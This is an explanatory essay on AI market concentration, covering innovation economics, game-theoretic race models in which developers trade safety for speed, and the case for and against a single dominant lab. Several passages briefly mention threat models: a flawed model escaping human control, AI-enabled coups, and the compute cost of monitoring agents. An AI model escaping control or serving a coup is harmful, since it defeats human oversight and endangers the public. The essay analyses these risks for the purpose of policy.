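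Renting a model doesn't give a follower everything the leader has. Mink notes that staff at the leading labs have had more time to learn which tasks to hand over and when to step in. Running agents safely also costs money. OpenAI estimated that monitoring agents takes about 20% as much computing as the agents use.

The agents cost even more. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up 62% in a month. A follower with 200 researchers who each used that much on 250 days a year would pay $120 million a year, about a third of Z.ai's annualized spending on research compute in early 2025. The same work costs OpenAI less because it runs its own models and doesn't pay another company's profit margin.

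Google and Meta can afford such bills, and both have strong models of their own. A lab with a tenth of their compute could use equally good models and still run far fewer agents and experiments. Automation is therefore more likely to widen the leaders' lead over small labs than over one another.

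## Market concentration and the speed of progress

If no more than three rich labs remain at the frontier, AI could advance more slowly because they gain less from each new model, or faster because they have more money for research. Economists have argued about this trade-off since the 1940s, mostly for other industries.

### Why a monopolist might wait or hurry

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year from its current model and would earn 150 from a better one. If an outsider built the better model instead, the two would compete, with the outsider earning 60 and the former monopolist 40.

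If no outsider can enter, the monopolist gains only 50 from the new model, because it gives up the 100 it was already earning. An outsider starting from nothing would gain 60. A project that costs 55 is therefore worth doing for the outsider but not for the monopolist. Economists call this the replacement effect. Arrow (1962) derived it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* for inventions that cut production costs. A monopolist sells less than a competitive industry would, so it saves less from the same cut in unit costs. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the monopolist sells half as much, so a small cut is worth about half as much to it.

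In Arrow's analysis, the monopolist faces no threat from new entrants. He considered a temporary monopoly closer to competition, because others can break it with their own innovations. OpenAI's lead in 2023 was this kind of temporary monopoly.

The result can also fail for new products, because a monopolist can sell the old version cheaply to some customers and the new one at a high price to others, as AI labs do with their small and large models. But *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* (Moresi and Schwartz, 2023) finds that a monopolist's incentive to innovate is no greater than a competitor's if the new product is just a better version of the old one, which describes most new AI models fairly well.

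Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that the threat of a competitor can reverse Arrow's ranking. If an outsider is certain to build the new model unless the monopolist builds it first, the monopolist will earn 150 by getting there first and 40 otherwise. It can therefore spend up to 110 to be first, while the outsider has only 60 to gain. The difference of 50 is the profit lost to competition, since the two companies would together earn 100 instead of 150.

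The monopolist can gain more than the outsider even if the threat is uncertain. If the outsider would otherwise succeed with probability p, the monopolist gains 50 + 60p from building the model itself. This exceeds the outsider's gain of 60 when p is above one in six.

*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) sets out the strong assumptions that pre-emption of this kind depends on. The biggest spender must be almost sure to win, a patent must keep everyone else out, and the monopolist must have no competitors in the old technology. None of these holds for frontier AI. If several labs already share the market, each bears only part of the loss when a new lab enters, so each has less reason to spend heavily to keep it out.

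Uncertainty also weakens the case for pre-emption. In *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984), research spending raises the chance of a discovery without guaranteeing it, and the incumbent wins less than half the time. The result is clearest when the new product makes the old one worthless. In the example, a successful outsider would earn the full 150 and the incumbent nothing. The incumbent would gain 50 + 100p from innovating, where p is the outsider's chance of success. This is less than 150 unless p is 1. But if the old product remains a good substitute, the incumbent may invest more than the outsider.

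An outsider with the new model could also sell it to the monopolist for any price between 60 and 110, and both would be better off. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) shows that if such sales are possible, an outsider who is better at research always wins the race to invent, though the monopoly can survive by buying the invention. Google's deal with Windsurf resembles such a sale.

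### Profits as a source of research money

Joseph Schumpeter argued in the 1930s and 1940s that large companies are a more stable base for research than small companies in perfectly competitive markets, because large companies have profits to spend and can expect to keep more of what their discoveries earn. Arrow accepted part of this argument, because a corporation with many small projects can bear the failure of any one of them, while a company with a single project has nobody to insure it.

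Imitation strengthens Schumpeter's case. If a competitor copies the outsider's new model after four months and price competition then wipes out the profit, the outsider earns 20 instead of 60, so research that costs 30 is no longer worth doing. This is a concern for frontier labs because they rely mainly on secrecy and speed, and followers catch up within months.

But imitation also weakens the replacement effect, because a lab whose current model will soon be obsolete has little profit to protect. For example, less than three months after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released a much cheaper model of similar quality. A secure monopolist would have had good reason to delay the cheaper model, but OpenAI had less reason to because a competitor would probably have offered something similar soon.

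Google's history fits both theories. Its advertising profits paid for the research that produced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. But OpenAI, which had no search business to protect, bet on language models first. This looks like the replacement effect, although Korinek and Vipra say the rise of these models surprised Google, which is different from deliberately holding back. Meta makes its money from advertising, so it had little to lose by giving its Llama models away.

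Most independent labs have no such profits and depend on investors. Microsoft, for example, had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. For these labs, Schumpeter's argument applies to expected profits. If it came to seem that rivals would always copy new models before the labs could recover their costs, investors could stop funding the labs even while sales were growing.

### The inverted U

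Progress might be fastest at a moderate level of competition if too little and too much both discourage research. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found this inverted-U pattern among 311 companies listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents in 17 industries, weighting each by how often later patents cited it. Their measure of competition, c, is one minus the industry's average profit margin after the cost of capital, so it equals 1 when companies only cover their costs.

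After allowing for differences between industries and years, they estimated that patenting is proportional to

exp(387.46c − 204.55c²).

This curve peaks at c = 387.46 / (2 × 204.55) = 0.947, which corresponds to a profit margin of about 5%. Patenting is about 36% lower than at this peak when the margin is 10%, and 44% lower when the margin is zero.

A successful invention can reduce competition, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that competition affects innovation. Aghion and colleagues therefore used changes in competition caused by privatization under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market and decisions by Britain's competition authority, and found almost the same curve.

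They explain the pattern with a model of two companies that are either level or one step apart. Suppose the leader in an uneven industry earns 100 and the laggard earns nothing:

- If competition is mild, so that level companies earn 40 each, pulling ahead is worth 60 and catching up is worth 40.
- If competition is fierce, so that level companies earn 10 each, pulling ahead is worth 90 and catching up is worth only 10.

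Fiercer competition pushes companies that are level with their rivals to innovate faster, but it discourages those that have fallen behind. When competition is mild, companies are level most of the time, so more competition speeds up innovation. But when competition is already fierce, one company soon pulls ahead and the laggard is slow to respond, so more competition slows innovation down.

In this model, a company that is one step ahead does no research because its competitor would automatically copy its previous technology. This assumption fits AI badly, since leading AI labs keep spending heavily on research.

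Later studies disagree about the inverted U itself:

- *Innovation and competition* (2012) uses the same British data but allows for a break in the early 1980s. More competition went with more innovation until 1982, and there was no relationship after that.
- Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers, and suggests that British companies were technologically closer to one another.
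- Correa Allamand and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition and Innovation*, also studied American manufacturing, but found that technology advanced faster in more competitive industries.
- Garfinkel and Hammoudeh (2025), in *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, looked at how drug companies responded when American regulators gave a competitor's drug "breakthrough" status. The response generally followed an inverted U.

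In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, Gelman (2025) reanalysed the original data with different statistical methods. Gelman still found an inverted U, but only by assuming that the curve has the same shape in every industry. Gelman also doubts that profit margins and patent counts are good measures of competition and innovation.

Those measures would work even worse for AI. A lab that loses money while it expands would score above 1, the top of the scale for competition, however few competitors it had. We therefore can't use the curve to work out how many frontier labs would be best. Gilbert's survey of the wider evidence gives a rough guide. Large companies seem to benefit more from innovations that cut their own costs, but there is little evidence that monopoly encourages new products and some evidence that competition does.

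### Why near-equals race and laggards give up

Suppose the first company to make a discovery wins a prize worth 100, and staying in the race to the end costs 40. A follower with a 45% chance of winning expects to make 5, so it continues. With a 30% chance, it expects to lose 10 and should give up. Once it does, the leader can slow down without losing the prize.

A tiny head start can be enough to keep a competitor out of a race that costs so much that two companies can't both expect a profit. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues study a race in which a company's chance of discovery rises with its research experience. At first, both companies would expect a loss if neither ever gave up. As they gain experience, the leader is the first to reach the point where it should stay in whatever its competitor does. The follower would then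 have to quit, and because it can foresee this, it never starts.

The result depends on the follower having no way to get ahead. If research has several stages, a follower might complete one first and become the favourite. If the companies can't see each other's progress, the follower might overtake the leader before the leader can react. In both cases, companies that are nearly level compete hard, and a company gives up only when it falls too far behind. Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the leader relies on the knowledge it has built up and the follower works harder.

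Frontier AI looks more like a race in which followers can overtake the leader. xAI had a model in the top three on Arena within 17 months of its founding. Labs also keep their best models private for a time, which gives followers a reason to stay in the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that this secrecy also makes it harder for labs to sustain a slower, safer pace.

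Some labs that fell behind have stopped trying to build frontier models, as Inflection AI and Character.AI did in 2024 after Microsoft and Google hired their founders. But a lab several months behind the frontier can still sell a cheap model, so it has a reason to continue even if it never expects to lead.

### What has happened in AI

OpenAI released seven updates to GPT-4 in under 20 months. Together they more than tripled its speed and let it handle 16 times as much text. The model's Arena rating rose from 1186 to 1340, which means users would prefer the newest version to the original about 71% of the time. Korinek and Vipra noticed that OpenAI often released an update shortly after a competitor took first place, as Google did in August 2024. OpenAI continued to respond quickly in the following years, twice retaking first place from Google within about three weeks.

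Labs can't develop a new frontier model in two or three weeks, so these launches are better evidence that competition affects release dates than that it speeds up research. OpenAI held GPT-4 back for months when nobody else had a comparable model, though it used much of that time for safety work.

AI capabilities have grown faster as the gap between the leading labs has narrowed, judging by METR's time horizons. But over the same period, labs also bought far more compute and used AI for more of their research, so we can't tell how much of the acceleration came from competition.

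Prices are clearer evidence of competition. CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026), which the technology trade association commissioned from the consultancy RBB Economics, says prices are "plunging" and takes this as a sign of effective competition. A monopolist would also cut its price if its costs fell, but by less. Suppose the cost of serving a million tokens falls from $10 to $1, and demand falls linearly as the price rises, reaching zero at $30. The price would fall by 90% under competition, from $10 to $1, but by only 22.5% under a monopoly, from $20 to $15.50.

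The price of generating text with OpenAI's models has fallen 92%, which looks much more like competition than monopoly, although OpenAI's own costs are private. A lab that takes the lead can still charge more for a while, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

Some of the money labs spend on research pays for experiments that other labs have already done. If two labs each spend $4 billion and half of each lab's experiments duplicate the other's, together they learn what one lab could learn for $6 billion. A merger would speed up progress only if the merged lab spent more than $6 billion on research. Even then, it might not try some ideas that separate labs would have tried. Arrow thought this variety was particularly valuable early on, when nobody knows which approach will work.

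Competition has also made labs more secretive. Google published the Transformer design in 2017, and others built an industry on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Arrow argued that knowledge does the most good when everyone can use it for free, but that a company earns more by keeping it to itself. Competition can therefore make each lab work faster while discoveries spread more slowly between labs. Chinese developers, which still publish many of their methods and model weights, are a partial exception.

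Universities have fallen furthest behind. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Almost no academic group can afford a frontier training run, let alone the experiments that precede it. Academics can still study open-weight models and test ideas that require cheaper experiments, and they did much of the work behind Kimi K3's attention design. But Arrow expected companies to underinvest most in basic research, which universities have traditionally done. If academics can't test their ideas on large models, labs may miss some good ideas.

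### How to tell the theories apart

High spending and frequent releases fit several of these theories. We would learn more from how a lab's research budget changes after its competitive position shifts.

| Theory | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Replacement effect | A lab with a secure lead cuts research or holds back finished models that would compete with its own products |
| Pre-emption | An incumbent raises spending when a newcomer becomes a serious threat, or buys the newcomer's technology |
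| Schumpeter's argument | Labs cut research after price wars or copying reduce their expected profits |
| Patent races | Labs spend most when they are nearly level, and those that fall far behind give up |

The existing evidence best fits the patent-race model, since the leaders are close together and spend heavily, and a few laggards have dropped out. There is little evidence for the replacement effect, but no frontier lab has had a secure monopoly, so it hasn't really been tested. Schumpeter's argument hasn't been properly tested either, because investors have kept funding research despite falling prices, but a long slump in investment would test it.

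Frequent changes of leader may be a sign of hidden barriers to entry rather than an open market. In Etro's *Innovation by Leaders*, when anyone can enter, an incumbent that can commit to its research spending first invests more than any outsider, which makes it likely to stay ahead. In AI, the cost of compute could be such a barrier, since it limits competition to a few labs that take turns leading.

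### Faster progress and benefits to users

Faster progress doesn't necessarily make users better off. In the invented example, the new model arrives whether the monopolist or the outsider builds it. If the monopolist builds it, it earns 150 and customers pay the monopoly price, whereas if the outsider does, the two companies earn only 100 between them, partly because competition lowers prices. Arrow found that customers may gain nothing even in a competitive industry, because the inventor of a modest cost reduction can charge a royalty equal to the whole saving, which leaves the price unchanged.

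A lab can also advance the frontier with a model it uses only for its own research. Users get nothing from that model until the lab sells it or uses it to build something they can buy.

Users can also gain without any advance at the frontier. When DeepSeek does a task for a small fraction of what Claude Opus 4.5 costs, customers benefit immediately, even though the model can do nothing new. The low price also reduces what Anthropic can earn from its next model. If that eventually led investors to cut research budgets, customers would get lower prices now but slower progress later.

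## Race models: the number of rivals and the size of the lead

Competition could also speed up AI by giving labs a reason to skip safety work. Race models isolate this danger in mathematical games where each developer decides how careful to be, knowing that being careful slows it down and that a rival may finish first. In most of the models, a race is safer with fewer rivals or with a leader that is well ahead, but in one of them a close race can be safer.

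### A race in which caution costs speed

Most later models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

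A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing to another. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second-best team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

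- It can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) on average.
- It can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ.

Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which is the same as se being greater than Δ. The leader is therefore secure as long as its safety is no higher than Δ/e. It wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

s = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e.

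Armstrong and colleagues state this result without the algebra. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a limiting case of a more general model.

If enmity is 0.5, the size of the lead makes a large difference:

- With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower would get 0.2 by letting the leader win and 0.2 by overtaking, so it has nothing to gain from overtaking.
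- With a lead of 0.5, the leader chooses full safety.
- With no lead at all, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been close to level for much of 2026, and all three do safety work, so the last case is not a literal forecast. It follows from the strong assumptions that each unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit, the team with the highest score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, and a disaster is equally bad for every team. Fudenberg and Koh point out another limitation: each team decides only once, so none can respond when a rival becomes more careful.

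### More teams and more information

Once capabilities are known, the formula depends only on the gap between the top two teams, not on the number of teams, so the third-place team could leave the race without changing anything. If the second and third teams merged and became more capable, the leader would have to be less careful.

Extra teams raise the danger because they make a close second more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assume that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. The average gap between the top two of n teams is then μ/(n + 1). If μ is 1, the gap averages 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five.

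The maximum, μ, also measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Giving up all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which is enough to offset the largest possible difference in skill if μ is 1, but only a fifth of it if μ is 5. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with enmity set at 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
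|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In every column, the outcome is safest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team in this position can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only endanger a victory it would have had anyway. Each team then chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the level is 1 / (0.5 × 5) = 0.4.

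More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. This is less likely with more teams, so the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1% with five.

Publishing everyone's capabilities is safer than keeping them private when μ is 1 in the table, and more dangerous when μ is 5. Labs' capabilities are partly public, because labs publish test results for the models they sell but keep their newest models private.

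### When luck decides part of the race

In the original model, the best score wins even if it is ahead by a hair. Research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that a higher score only makes victory more likely. In their two-player model, a side whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A competitor that leads by 0.2 in the score wins 69% of the time if m is 4 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the competitor with the better score always wins and the Δ/e formula applies again.

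When luck plays a larger part in who wins, cutting corners is less tempting because it gives a smaller advantage. Two sides that know they are level choose safety equal to 2/(me), capped at 1, where m is how decisive the race is and e is enmity. With enmity of 0.5, they choose full safety when m is 4 and safety of 0.2 when m is 20. A tie therefore leads to very low safety only if the race is very decisive.

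Competition between labs has not been very decisive so far. Labs have often lost first place within weeks and stayed in business, and a company can be behind on quality but ahead on revenue. Competition would become more decisive if AI-run research turned a small lead into a permanent one. Labs that expect this to happen might cut corners on safety, even if they are wrong.

Decisiveness also determines whether rivals should know about each other's progress. Both can relax if they learn that they are far apart, but may cut corners if they learn that they are close. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is above 6, and less dangerous when it is below 6.

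Secrecy can lead a country to race against a competitor that is behind. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this case to illustrate their model, but it is better evidence of how badly rivals can misjudge each other than of how they trade safety for speed.

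They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides become less careful, because each side's caution then reduces only part of the risk but still slows that side down just as much. This probably describes AI better than the original assumption, since a lab in second place can also have a serious accident.

### Followers that gamble

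In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead never makes safety worse, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that it can. In their model, two rival states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker and safer version, or wait to learn more.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why a follower might gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys a version it doesn't fully understand, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance that nothing happens and it loses anyway. Count a win as 0, a disaster as −1 and a loss as −e:

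- Waiting is worth −e.
- Gambling is worth −0.1 − 0.7e, which is better if e is greater than one third.

A follower is dangerous when it is close enough to have a chance of winning but too far behind to win safely. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 2%, it will gamble only if e is above 0.83. If it draws level, it can deploy something equally powerful with less risk, and it also has a good chance of winning by waiting.

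This gives a different answer on how large a lead should be. A clear leader is safer than a tie unless enmity is high and the follower's technology is strong, in which case a tie is safer. Stafford and colleagues find a similar pattern both with three players and when no amount of waiting makes the technology completely safe. But these results describe the least dangerous of the possible equilibria, so a real race could go worse.

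A struggling AI lab probably has less reason to gamble than a state that fears military defeat. The lab can sell a cheap model from several months behind the frontier, so losing the race need not ruin it. But a lab with huge compute bills and investors about to pull out could closely resemble the follower in the example.

The model also implies that safety research can backfire. In one example, with enmity of 0.3, neither player ever deploys its most powerful version if doing so carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, but both always do if the risk is below about 17%. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. A much larger reduction would still help, because players who always deploy can't become any more reckless.

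A leader might also persuade a follower to leave the race. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the leader shares some of its discoveries if the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and to the bargain in which countries give up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The deal doesn't work if the two are nearly level, because the follower then has too good a chance of winning.

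### Who gets cheap compute

Teams in the models above can't buy more capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. In their model, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

(safety compute)^α × (performance compute)^(−θβ).

α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ).

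Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer starts with a 50% chance of avoiding a disaster, which is odds of 1. The price of chips then rises, and it halves both kinds of compute:

- If θ is 2, its odds rise to 0.5^(−0.5) = 1.41, a 59% chance of avoiding a disaster.
- If θ is 0.5, its odds fall to 0.5^0.25 = 0.84, a 46% chance.

When developers are identical, expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that the difficulty of making systems safe grows faster than extra compute can offset. Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. We therefore don't know whether a tax on AI chips, by making compute more expensive, would make AI safer or more dangerous.

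In the model, a large enough discount on compute for one developer can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because nobody else can then compete and the favoured developer can spend freely on safety. A small discount can increase the danger, because the favoured developer still has a serious competitor and may put too much of its cheap compute into performance.

This is a strong argument for a single leader, but it assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, as Jensen and colleagues state in a footnote. Under that assumption, a developer with no serious competitor gains nothing from improving performance further. But a real lab can charge more for a better model even without competitors, so it might keep spending its cheap compute on performance.

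Cloud companies already offer some labs better terms than others, and a government could do the same for the lab it considered most careful. Jensen and colleagues find that this works if the lab is much more careful than its competitors, meaning that it believes safety is harder to achieve. Helping a lab that is only somewhat more careful often makes a disaster more likely. Outsiders would struggle to tell which kind of lab they were helping.

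### Splitting the industry into more labs

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of companies affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the model, each company divides scarce resources between reaching AGI first and making it safe. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

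The result depends on holding the industry's total resources fixed. In practice, a new lab may bring in new investors, and some of their money may go to safety. A merger could also reduce total spending. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, rules on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer each improve welfare in some circumstances.

They also find that, beyond a critical market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. As an invented example, suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, that a disaster is worth −100 to every company, and that a disaster has a 60% chance of happening whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so every company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a competitor builds it, the company faces the same danger without the prize, an outcome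 worth −60, so it would rather win the race itself.

Gan's model of the period in which AI overtakes human scientists also links more labs to harder racing. It works out how much an extra month's delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard (each month's risk of catastrophe, added up) before a lab would accept the delay. With N labs, the required reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is how much labs discount the future, κ is how much a head start improves their chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake for the labs. With Gan's baseline figures, a lab with no rivals would accept a month's delay to reduce the hazard by 0.25 points. With two labs, the reduction would have to be 5 points, with three labs 8.3 points, and with five labs 12.5 points.

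The increase from one lab to two is the largest, so going from five labs to three would achieve much less than ending the race altogether. But the exact figures depend on κ, which Gan chose so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on research. They also depend on the assumption that the industry's total hazard doesn't change with the number of labs. If each lab adds a hazard of its own, labs may put less compute into research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

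Labs could also end the race in this model without removing any rivals. If they all published their findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace they would choose together. But publishing would also help foreign competitors.

### The case for and against a single dominant developer

A lab with no serious rival could delay a dangerous AI system for a year without losing customers to a competitor. This is the best safety argument for a monopoly, and most race models support it. But the models include only the danger that developers cut corners to win, and the winner in them is more careful than a real company might be.

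In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is far enough ahead chooses full safety because it would lose everything in a disaster and gives up only speed to prevent one. A real monopolist would have to pay for safety and would bear only part of the damage. Suppose a $2 billion precaution removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of harm, saving the public $10 billion on average. If the company can lose at most its own value of $100 billion, the precaution saves it only $1 billion on average, so it has no financial reason to pay for it. Models in which a disaster ends every company's profits, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, include the company's own loss but leave out the public's.

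The prospect of a monopoly can also make the race for it more dangerous. If the winner will control the industry for decades, losing is worse, so enmity is higher. With a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 cuts the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2. A monopoly might be safe once a company has it, but several labs would first have to compete for it.

The winner could also misuse its power. Korinek and Vipra warn that if AI could do all intellectual work, a concentrated market would probably give the companies that controlled it unprecedented economic, political and social power. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems loyal to a few leaders could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation people have always needed to seize power. The danger is greater if one small group has the best systems and nobody else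 has comparable ones to resist with. In the race models above, this would not be a disaster, because the winner's AI did what the winner wanted.

Concentration also changes how errors spread. Suppose that each developer's model has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw:

- If one developer supplies everyone, there is a 10% chance that the flaw affects everyone at once.
- If four developers make independent mistakes, the chance that all four models have such a flaw is 0.01%, but the chance that at least one does is 34%.

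Whether it is safer to have one developer or several depends on the kind of disaster. Having four developers instead of one is more dangerous if a single flawed model could escape human control and cause a global catastrophe, but much safer if the main worry is that hospitals, banks and power companies all fail on the same day. Jensen and colleagues' main model assumes that any developer can cause a disaster that harms everyone, which favours having fewer developers. In practice, labs use similar methods and sometimes train on each other's outputs, so their mistakes are not independent and having several labs gives less protection than these figures suggest.

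A monopoly would have no competitors to show what it could do better. If one lab's model resists a type of misuse and another's doesn't, a regulator can ask the second lab why. With only one lab, the regulator would find it hard to tell whether a poor result reflects the limits of the technology or a lack of effort. Employees who disagree with a monopolist's approach to safety also have nowhere else to do the same work. According to Korinek and Vipra, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its increasingly commercial direction. OpenAI could have ignored their disagreement much more easily if the industry had room for only one lab.

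A supporter of concentration could reply that a regulated monopoly would be easier to watch. Inspectors would have to understand only one company's models and data centres, and the company couldn't excuse a shortcut by pointing to a competitor. Korinek and Vipra accept that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments may have to give up some competition for safety. They also suggest borrowing from the regulation of utilities such as electricity. But the utility rules they discuss, such as charging similar customers the same price, deal with fair access and would not make a model safer.

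A regulator also has to be able to overrule the company it watches. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that talk of a race between nations already lets large AI companies present demands for accountability as harmful to the national interest, and makes the companies seem "too strategically important, to fail". This would be a bigger problem with one company than with three. Customers could switch to another lab if a regulator ordered one of three to withdraw a dangerous model. But if there were only one lab, withdrawing its model might stop much of the economy from working, and the regulator would be under great pressure to let the model stay.

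A national monopoly wouldn't end the race unless foreign labs were too far behind to compete. The best Chinese models have usually been months behind the American ones, so a single American developer could still say that it had no time to be more cautious.

A regulator strong enough to control a monopoly might not need a monopoly to slow AI development. In Gan's model, several labs that follow the pace best for the group go no faster than a single lab would. If a government could enforce that pace on three labs, it would get the same delay and keep the critics, comparisons and alternative suppliers that come with having several labs. Three labs would be harder to inspect than one, but the extra work looks small next to the risks of depending on a single company.

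## When a leader would choose to slow down

Even without a regulator, a lab might slow down if it feared losing its own profits. Suppose a lab expects profits worth $100 billion on its present schedule and $110 billion on a faster one, but the faster schedule adds a probability p of a disaster that would end the industry. The faster schedule is then worth $110 billion × (1 − p), which is less than $100 billion if p is above about 9%. A completely selfish lab would therefore refuse a 20% risk but accept a 5% one.

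A lab that slows down while a competitor takes the faster schedule still faces the same risk of disaster, and it loses customers as well. Two models from autumn 2026 address when labs would hold back despite this.

### Racing or keeping to a safe pace

In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability a year. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and society's preparations, rises by g units a year, with g between 0 and 1.

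There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can end both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate, λ, is the probability per year of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. It depends on how far the leader is above the threshold, and can rise with that distance. Until a disaster, each firm's profit is proportional to

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

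α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies:

- **Racing:** a firm always develops at full speed.
- **Pacing:** firms that are level advance to the threshold and then rise with it at speed g. If they are already above it, they pause until it catches up, unless it is too far below. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader slows down only if that pays.

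The simplest case has the same hazard rate everywhere above the threshold. Suppose that α − β is 0.10, g is 0.5, and firms discount future profits at a rate, r, of 0.12 a year. Two firms that start level on the threshold and keep to it increase their profits by 0.5 × 0.10, or 5%, a year. In multiples of current annual profit, this is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (0.12 − 0.05) = 1 / 0.07, or about 14.3.

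If both race, their profits grow by 10% a year, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would. Racing is worth

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.02 + λ).

The two values are equal when λ = (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.05. We also need α and β separately to find which strategies are equilibria, where neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone. The table assumes α = 0.16 and β = 0.06.

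| Hazard rate, λ | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 14.3 | 25 | Racing |
| 0.05 | 39% | 14.3 | 14.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.06 | 45% | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.10 | 63% | 14.3 | 8.3 | Pacing |

In this example, firms prefer to race unless ten years of racing carry at least a 39% risk of disaster. The public would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. The firms count only their lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

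When safety progresses faster, firms give up less growth by waiting for it, so pacing becomes attractive at lower levels of risk. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing is worth 25, and firms prefer it to racing at any hazard rate above 0.02. But the model assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. Labs do much of the safety research themselves and need capable models for some of it.

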